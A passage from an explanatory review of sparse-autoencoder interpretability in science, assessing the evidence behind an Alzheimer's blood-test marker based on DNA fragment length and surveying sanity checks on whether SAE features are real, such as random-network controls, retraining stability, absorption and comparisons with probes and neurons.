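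Pleiades computes activations for single fragments, but a diagnosis applies to a person, who has many millions of them. The Prima Mente team therefore kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's, then trained a classifier on their activations. The classifier combines the activations from each region into one vector, then combines the region vectors into a single vector for the person, which it uses to predict the diagnosis. It learns how much weight to give each fragment and each region.

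The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. The samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, but the study is still small because the classifier had only 81 people to learn from.

### From nine features to eleven measurements

The researchers first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades, whose activations the disease classifier uses. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This shows that the activations contain information about length and methylation, but not which of the two the classifier relies on.

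To find out, the researchers trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer, using cell-free DNA from the pretraining data and no diagnoses. They then ranked its features by gradient attribution. In its usual form, this method gives feature $i$ the score

$$a_i = z_i \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's strength and $y$ is the classifier's output. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were removed. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3, and each extra unit raises the output by 0.2. Its score is 0.6. A feature with a strength of 10 scores only 0.1 if each unit raises the output by 0.01. The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line as the feature shrinks to zero, which is not generally true of a classifier like this one.

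Selectivity, the score used for the butterflies, compares a feature with the labels directly. Gradient attribution measures how much the feature affects the classifier's output, so a feature that differs between patients and controls still scores zero if the output doesn't depend on it.

Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. The result is less surprising if most of the SAE's other features also correlate with length, because almost any nine features would then have done so.

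The researchers also projected the activations onto three principal components and found that fragments lie along a U-shaped curve, ordered by length. They looked for special lengths by measuring how sharply the curve bends. In the results they report a minimum of curvature around 167 base pairs, but in the discussion they call it a peak. This inconsistency matters little, because biologists already knew that 147 and 167 were the important lengths.

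The researchers then set out to replace Pleiades with something simpler. For each of 354 regions, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the wrapped part of the DNA, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. To reduce batch effects, they replaced each person's values with their ranks among that person's regions. For example, if a laboratory delay raised the average length in every region by five base pairs, the ranks would stay the same.

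They then drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. A logistic regression used these measures to predict the diagnosis, by taking their weighted sum and converting it into a probability.

This simple model is the study's most useful product for other researchers because any laboratory with suitable sequencing data can calculate eleven length measures and check the prediction without access to Pleiades or the SAE.

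But resampling gives limited protection against chance. As with the butterfly features, the best of many candidates can score well by luck. With 81 people, the best of 2,478 independent measures unrelated to the disease would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.74. It would also tend to score well in most of the resamples, because they all come from the same 81 people. Confirming the marker therefore requires data from people who were not used to select it.

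### Results on 25 people

The test set was 25 people from OPTIMA, a long-running Oxford study of memory and ageing. They differed from the training group mainly in age, how doctors made the diagnosis, and how the samples were collected and sequenced. For comparison, the researchers applied the same selection procedure to methylation measures and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

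| Measures used | Task | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | Alzheimer's | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | Alzheimer's | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell-type estimates | Alzheimer's | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | Alzheimer's | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell-type estimates | Alzheimer's | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | Alzheimer's | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
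| Final classifier | Parkinson's | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

The result for fragment length is probably not pure luck. If the 25 people were split as evenly as possible, a classifier that guessed at random would reach 0.78 or more only about 1% of the time. But the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the classifier could be anywhere from almost worthless in a clinic to excellent.

The data don't establish that fragment length is better than methylation. The interval for methylation extends to 0.79, just above the score for length. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both scores come from the same people, so a paired comparison would be more informative. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap of 0.23 would be about 1.4 standard errors. The errors would need a correlation of roughly 0.5 for the gap to reach the usual significance threshold.

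Goodfire also says that methylation and cell-type estimates add to the signal from length, because the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.84 when all three are combined. The test set has about 12 patients, so moving one patient from below every control to above every control would raise the AUROC by 0.08. A rise of 0.06 is therefore very weak evidence that the combination is better. The researchers also tried six sets of measures on the same 25 people, so the highest score is probably somewhat inflated.

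The Parkinson's result is more precise. The width of its interval suggests a sample of about 115 people, if the groups were equal in size. Goodfire interprets the score of 0.51 as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to neurodegenerative diseases, but a classifier that had learned some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on a Parkinson's dataset. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need patients with each disease and healthy controls, all recruited and sampled in the same way.

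### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

Like the butterflies' subspecies names, the diagnoses affected how the features were ranked but not how the SAE was trained. The SAE and gradient attribution added evidence, beyond what the probes had shown, that the classifier depends much more on length than on methylation. Goodfire calls this use of interpretability "hypothesis triage". Prima Mente needed it because it had thousands of possible markers and limited laboratory time, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*.

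Triage may not have required an SAE. The researchers could have measured how the classifier's output changes along the directions found by the length and methylation probes. They could also have altered the methylation marks in the input, or trimmed the fragments, and checked whether the prediction changed. Since they already had a probe for length, they did not need an SAE's ability to find signals that nobody had thought to probe for.

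The comparison in the table needs only summary statistics and logistic regression, so anyone with the same samples who thought to include fragment length would have got the same scores without Pleiades. Someone familiar with cancer research might well have thought of it. But this team had expected methylation to matter most, and the analysis of Pleiades changed what they tested.

Earlier Alzheimer's research had also looked at fragment length. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study, published as a conference abstract in 2020, that found less DNA at the usual peaks of about 166 and 500 base pairs in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy older people. This conflicts with Goodfire's statement that the literature had tied the disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

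In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in median fragment length between 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 controls (165 base pairs). This doesn't contradict the result from Pleiades, because the eleven measures use each region's rank within a person and largely discard any overall shift in length. The proposed marker is therefore a subtle regional pattern that a simple measurement of average fragment length is unlikely to reproduce.

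### Sample handling

Fragment length is unusually sensitive to how people collect, store and process blood. Liu and colleagues list the type of tube, the delay before processing, repeated freezing and thawing, and the chemistry used to prepare DNA for sequencing among the factors that affect it. Eating also affects it. In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal and had fallen after two hours. If patients had eaten before giving blood and controls had not, a classifier could learn that difference and appear to detect Alzheimer's.

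Macías and colleagues had a similar problem. Long pieces of DNA that don't belong in a cell-free sample made up 55% of the DNA in patients' samples and 42% in controls'. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), but the amount of this DNA correlated with the measured methylation, so the researchers had to adjust for it. After they did so and corrected for the number of sites tested, no single methylation site differed significantly between patients and controls.

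Using ranks helps against a disturbance that affects all regions alike, but less against one that affects some regions more than others. For example, in a common type of blood collection tube, white blood cells break down if the laboratory waits too long to process the blood, and their DNA mixes with the DNA already in the sample. Cell types differ in methylation in the study's regions, and methylation is related to fragment length, so the extra DNA could change how the regions rank.

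The OPTIMA result is somewhat reassuring, because a handling error confined to the training study would be unlikely to help distinguish patients from controls in samples from elsewhere. However, a difference between the two groups that occurs in both studies still could. For example, people with dementia may take different medicines, eat less or have more trouble attending a morning appointment. Records of when each person last ate and how long each tube stood before processing would help researchers check for such differences.

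### What the classifier uses and what the disease does

Gradient attribution can show that the classifier's output depends on fragment length, but not why length differs between the patients and controls in the training data. Goodfire notes in its limitations that length may track real pathology or correlate with a confounder, and that establishing a mechanism would take experiments.

The study's biological interpretation goes a little beyond its data. The eleven measures include regions associated with all four cell types it considered, and the researchers take this to suggest that altered DNA from both neural and immune cells predicts the disease. But a region is "neural" here because neural cells have distinctive methylation there, and most of the fragments from that region in a blood sample probably still come from white blood cells. A useful measure in a neural region therefore doesn't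 prove that dying brain cells supplied the fragments. The cell-type estimates, which address this question more directly, predicted Alzheimer's hardly better than chance.

The researchers also found that some of the informative regions lie within 10,000 base pairs of known Alzheimer's risk genes or of genes that could plausibly be involved. But they had chosen the regions for their relevance to brain and immune cells, which means many nearby genes would look plausible whether or not the regions were informative. Counting how often the 354 original regions lie near such genes would give a baseline.

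A diagnostic test can work without a known mechanism, as long as the correlation holds in new patients, but developing a treatment requires knowing much more. The disease might change fragment length through inflammation, the death of particular cells or the activity of enzymes that cut DNA, and correcting the length would not necessarily help the patient in any of these cases. The study did not include the experiments needed to support Goodfire's suggestion that the results could help identify targets for therapies.

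### The claim of a first major finding

Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page aimed at prospective customers, calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. It also says the marker was validated on an independent cohort and outperformed earlier classes of marker. The research report more cautiously calls the work an early proof of concept with "moderate generalization" and wide intervals, and says validation in larger groups is under way.

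The restrained version fits the evidence much better. The study proposed a specific hypothesis, which passed one small test on new people. That is more than most SAE candidates have done, but well short of a confirmed finding about Alzheimer's disease. Both companies also have a commercial interest in a stronger reading, since Goodfire sells interpretability services and Prima Mente wants regulatory approval for a test. Goodfire does include the words "if validated" in its account of the project for customers, and it promises a publication with experimental results.

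As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from a larger cohort or an outside replication of the eleven measures. The abstract of the ICML 2026 paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's or fragment length. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites, which could eventually provide a better test.

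The closest independent evidence comes from cancer researchers who have extended their methods to other diseases. For *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) sequenced cell-free DNA from 1,576 people. They built a classifier for liver disease that worked in a separate validation group, and saw changes in fragmentation in several other illnesses. In an interview for The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026), the lead researchers describe their results on neurodegenerative conditions as preliminary.

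*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, whose abstract is held in a data archive, reports that fragmentation patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people. The two abstracts have almost identical discovery and validation groups, so they probably describe overlapping data and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The archived abstract gives no accuracy for Alzheimer's, and the patterns it describes include much more than fragment length. The result makes the general idea more plausible but doesn't test Goodfire's version of it.

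A new marker would also have to compete with tests that doctors can already order. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) counts four blood tests cleared in the United States since May 2025, including one for the protein pTau217. GEN reports that Pleiades had a success rate of 89% in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when combined with protein markers such as pTau217. These figures are for the full model, so they don't show how much fragment length would add to a protein test.

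A decisive trial would fix the eleven measures and their weights in advance, then apply them to patients and controls whose blood was handled identically. With 200 people in each group, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.83. Measuring pTau217 in the same samples would show whether fragment length identifies any patients the protein test misses.

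## Whether the features are real: random models, retraining and simpler methods

Few SAE candidates will reach a trial with hundreds of patients, so researchers need easier ways to recognise features that are artefacts of the method. Most of the relevant experiments used language models, where SAEs have had the most scrutiny. These experiments showed that SAEs produce plausible features even from untrained networks, that retraining an SAE gives a partly different set of features, that features that seem general can fail to activate on some cases they should cover, and that simpler methods often work as well. Any of these problems could affect SAEs for proteins, cells or galaxies, but few studies in those fields have checked how badly.

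### Features from untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote a description and then used it to predict whether the feature fired on highlighted words. In the larger models, it did about as well for the random network as for the trained one, but the trained network had a clearer lead in the smallest models. When the researchers replaced every input word with fresh random noise to check the scoring, the scores fell almost to chance.

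A random network can produce such features because its input already has structure. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of concept directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ lists their strengths. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

Only the directions have changed, not the strengths, so an SAE may be able to recover $z$ even though $W$ is untrained. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a small random network with such a step seemed to preserve or even sharpen the sparse structure.

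The features did differ in what they responded to. In random networks, they mostly fired on one or a few particular words, whatever the layer. In trained networks, features in later layers fired on more varied words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained networks, not that they learn nothing. They also cite an experiment on chess games in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

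InterPLM has the most direct version of this control among the scientific studies. No feature from its shuffled network matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Lindsey and colleagues tested an untrained Evo 2 with a probe but not with an SAE. The main studies of photographs, single cells, microscope images and galaxies do not appear to have trained an SAE on an untrained network.

One random network is a small sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. The same analysis runs on $B$ random networks, and if $b$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

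$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With one random network, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 random networks. The gap between 0 and 143 concepts in InterPLM is convincing without a formal test, but a gap of 20% would not be.

The choice of what to randomise also matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve equations from physics. It compares each network with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, and requires a score above the 95th percentile of these comparison networks. A simpler test, shuffling a concept's values across grid points, was useless because every concept passed it easily. The concepts vary smoothly from point to point, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Shuffling labels among neighbouring image patches or amino acids would probably have the same flaw, but shuffling subspecies names among whole butterflies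 avoids it.

The control matters more for claims about the model, such as that Evo 2 has learned where exons begin, than for a finding such as a mark on a butterfly's wing, which a biologist can check on new specimens.

### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and restricted the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and SAEs of 73,728 features, and made three restricted versions:

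- In the frozen-decoder version, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine which inputs each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the threshold and the direction.
- In the soft-frozen version, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

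The soft-frozen SAE nearly matched a fully trained one. Descriptions of its features correctly predicted whether a passage would activate them 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained SAE. But a soft-frozen feature can still change substantially, because it only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If $r$ is that starting direction and $t$ is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, the feature can move to $0.8r + 0.6t$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with $t$. It can therefore learn a good deal about a concept, so the soft-frozen SAE's high score is weak evidence that random directions are enough.

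The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and their mixed results show that training the SAE clearly contributes something. The frozen versions explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. They were also worse at changing one fact about a subject without changing others, scoring around 0.6 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

On one test, however, random directions did as well as learned ones. The researchers chose the single best feature for each of several labelled concepts, such as the language or topic of a text, and measured how accurately it identified the concept. In one comparison, the frozen-decoder SAE and the trained SAE both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. The rediscovery tests on scenes, fish and proteins are very similar, because they also pick the best match from thousands of features. With so many candidates, some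 will correlate with almost any concept. Zhang, Yang and Li likewise found that random directions in single-cell models matched gene sets at least as often as SAE features did. Random directions would be an easy baseline to add to every rediscovery score.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes using a statistical method called knockoffs in studies that rank features against a label. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same relationships to the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature is kept only if its link to the label is clearly stronger than its copy's, which limits the share of chance findings among the features kept.

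Beating a random baseline doesn't show that a feature does what its label suggests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) accepted features from two small Pythia models if they fired unusually often just before a particular word. None of 16 artificial features, such as random directions and scrambled copies, met this criterion. The study then removed each accepted feature's contribution and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that word in particular. It did for 45% of the accepted features, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about equally often.

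The match with a word was therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted features did not have the expected effect to a measurable degree. Some may have a real role that the test missed, for example because other features have the same function. Causal tests on scientific models cover far fewer features, such as three glycine features in ESM2 and 50 features in one layer of Geneformer.

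### Retraining with a different seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. If the features reflect the structure of the activations, training with a different seed should produce much the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on the same activations of a Pythia model, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. Feature 12 in one SAE has no special relationship to feature 12 in the other, so they matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.

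A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner by encoder weights and by decoder directions, with both cosines at least 0.7. By this threshold, a direction (0.6, 0.8) matches (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.96, but does not match (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. Chance matches are common in two dimensions, but in this model's 768 dimensions the cosine of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.04, so a chance match at 0.7 is practically impossible.

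Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine training runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other run. Many of these features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a second SAE had nothing similar.

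Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which allowed them to estimate a reappearance rate for every feature:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a direction whose cosine with feature } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}$$

The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These SAEs agree with each other more than Paulo and Belrose's did, perhaps because the model and layer are different and features were matched only by decoder direction.

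Removing some of the stable features did far more damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect real structure. Two SAEs can find the same plane in activation space but represent it with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated this with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region, although their individual directions differed.

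Recurrence also helps distinguish learned features from those an SAE finds in an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, although descriptions of the features could still score highly. A researcher who looked only at the descriptions could have mistaken those features for learned concepts.

A researcher could filter features by recurrence with far fewer than 96 SAEs, for example by training five extra SAEs and keeping the features that reappear in at least four of them. A feature that reappears in 95% of retrained SAEs would pass this filter about 98% of the time, while one that reappears in 5% would pass about 3 times in 100,000.

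The filter would probably discard some rare traits, which are often the most interesting to a biologist. In GPT-2, the unstable features fired on 0.18% of words, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The filter also would not remove features caused by batch effects. A lime-green background or a badly stained plate is in the data in every training run, so its feature should recur as reliably as any other.

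Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE with similar sparsity, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. More training helped up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK SAE's features were still unstable after 10 billion words and word fragments.

Few scientific studies have tested whether separately trained SAEs find the same features. Vilars and colleagues did so for one pathology model and found that the score for islet cells varied widely between seeds. Beattie and colleagues found similar butterfly features in several SAEs, which is encouraging, but they did not measure how often features recur. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer of ESM2 but analysed only the one that best matched the labels.

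A conclusion can stay the same even if retraining the SAE changes the features behind it. In the Alzheimer's study, the nine most influential features all tracked DNA fragment length. If a second SAE produced nine different features that also tracked length, the hypothesis would be just as well supported.

### Dictionary size

The researcher chooses the number of features, and that choice affects what the features mean. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination.

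The sparsity penalty encourages this. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, a blue square needs two features with a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the combined one has a lower loss. In a TopK SAE, it also uses only one of the $k$ active features instead of two.

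To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues took GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 features and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured, and some of these duplicates resembled several of its features at once. The researchers also trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE, and it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

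They conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary size and suggest trying several for each task. A very specific feature, such as one for a red patch on one part of the wing, could be ideal for telling two butterflies apart but useless for measuring how red they are.

### Gaps in general features

The same saving can make a general feature miss some of the cases it should cover. Suppose every fin patch contains a "fin" direction $f$, and patches of the dorsal fin also contain a perpendicular direction $d$. Using both a fin feature and a dorsal feature on the dorsal fin patches takes a total strength of 2. If the dorsal feature instead points along $f + d$, it can reconstruct these patches perfectly on its own with a strength of 1.41. The fin feature then fires on every fin except the dorsal one.

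This is called absorption, and Bussmann and colleagues designed their Matryoshka SAE to reduce it. The fish are an illustration, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced absorption in a simulation with four known features, one of which occurred only with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

They then found it in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's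 ability to name the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Their measured rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the general feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated.

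Ordinary splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. The same study found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and a researcher who notices both can combine them. Adams and colleagues' separate features for different kinds of protein helix are probably similar. Absorption is harder to notice because an absorbed feature's strongest examples all look right.

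Absorption can corrupt measurements. Suppose photographs of two fish species each contain ten fin patches, and the dorsal fin covers five of them in the first species and two in the second. A fin feature that doesn't fire on dorsal fins would fire on five patches in the first species and eight in the second, so the second species would appear to have 60% more fin patches when both have ten.

It could also mislead someone who ranks features by how well they separate groups. If a general "red patch" feature doesn't fire on one butterfly subspecies because a more specific feature fires instead, the general feature will have high selectivity, and an expert might conclude that the subspecies lacks the patch. Both subspecies have the patch, though they do differ in some way, since the specific feature fires on only one of them.

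Beattie and colleagues, and Wu and Walmsley, used Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce the risk of absorption. But the main scientific studies don't report absorption rates, and AP and F1 count an absorbed case the same as any other miss.

Someone measuring a trait can avoid most of the problem by measuring the original activation along the fin feature's direction instead of using the feature's strength. In the example above, this gives 1 for every fin, dorsal or not. Real directions overlap, so the measurement would be noisier in practice. A probe trained on a few hundred labelled patches would probably be better still.

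### Probes on known concepts

Probes are also the main alternative to SAEs when the concept is already known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared classifiers trained on SAE features of the language model Gemma-2-9B with five standard methods trained on its original activations.

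For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method and then measured its performance on test data. When SAE classifiers were among the options, this procedure chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without them. SAEs brought no average improvement when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, although the researchers had expected them to help in these conditions because a short list of meaningful features should be harder to overfit. SAE classifiers also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

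The SAE features helped reveal labelling errors and misleading patterns in the datasets, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. Beattie and colleagues may therefore not have needed an SAE to find the mislabelled *Heliconius* photograph. An ordinary classifier could have flagged it by confidently predicting a different label.

Results in the sciences mostly agree. Trained probes or classifiers did better than the best SAE features at tracking cell identities in tissue and finding prophages in bacterial DNA. InterProt is a partial exception, since its SAE-based probes roughly matched ordinary ones. As Peng and colleagues argue, these results don't rule out using SAEs to find concepts that nobody has labelled, because a probe needs labels. For that purpose, SAE features should be compared with other candidates that need no labels, such as principal components, random directions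 or the network's own neurons.

### Native neurons

Goodfire trained the Evo 2 SAEs and used another SAE in its Alzheimer's study, but some of its researchers now argue that neurons may be good enough. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers were wrong to attribute neurons' mixed responses to superposition.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an older image network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated concepts, the retrained network, which was the same size, should have had the same problem. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were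 also interpretable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations. In preliminary audits, about 90% of these positive and negative sets had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. The exact shares depend on the cutoff for a strong activation and on what counts as one job.

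*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from November, tested another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text. This is an easy test for a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, because random text rarely mentions it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

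Arora, Wu and colleagues provide independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), where they report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a language model computes its output.

InterPLM seems to contradict this, since the neurons in its best layer of ESM2 matched 15 Swiss-Prot concepts and the SAE features matched 143. But by "neurons" Simon and Zou mean the 320 numbers that a layer passes to the next, while the work on language models means the hidden units inside a layer, of which this version of ESM2 has four times as many. Each hidden unit has its own nonlinear step, which favors representing a concept with a single unit. The numbers passed between layers have no such step, so a concept can just as well be represented by a combination of them.

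Both results could therefore be correct. A fairer comparison would count strongly positive and strongly negative values separately when scoring ESM2's hidden units against Swiss-Prot. It should also include a larger version of ESM2, because Simon and Zou used one with only 8 million parameters. Until someone does this for proteins, DNA, cells or galaxies, the evidence for native neurons comes from image and language models. InceptionV1 was also trained on labelled photographs, which may have made its neurons more likely to match familiar categories.

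SAEs could be useful even if superposition is rare, because they could also find perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists such directions as one of the causes of mixed neurons other than superposition.

### What a missing feature means

If an SAE has no feature for a concept, the model may still represent it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, where they knew which concepts were present. They placed 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active in each input. The rarest concept occurred in about 3 of every million inputs and the most common in about 6 of every 100. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, enough for one per concept.

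All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the concepts, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. Every concept was present in the data, so any concept not recovered was a failure of the SAE.

This test is extreme, with 32 independent concepts for every dimension, and recovery rates may be very different in real models. But the results are a reason for caution about the SAEs for Evo 2 and Pleiades, which use BatchTopK, and the SAEs for photographs and galaxies, which use Matryoshka training. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none.

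A dictionary can also lack a concept that the activations contain. The cause may be an unlucky seed, as with the Supreme Court citations, or more specific features may have absorbed the concept, or it may lie in a plane that every run divides differently.

A probe on the original activations is a better test of whether a model lacks a concept than a missing SAE feature is. If the probe can predict the concept on new data, the activations contain that information even if the SAE has no feature for it. So Kendiukhov's failure to find features for transcription factors doesn't settle whether Geneformer has learned about regulation. A failed probe doesn't prove absence either. There may be too few labels to train it, or the model may store the concept in a form that a linear probe detects poorly, as in Shi and colleagues' example of two concepts sharing one number.
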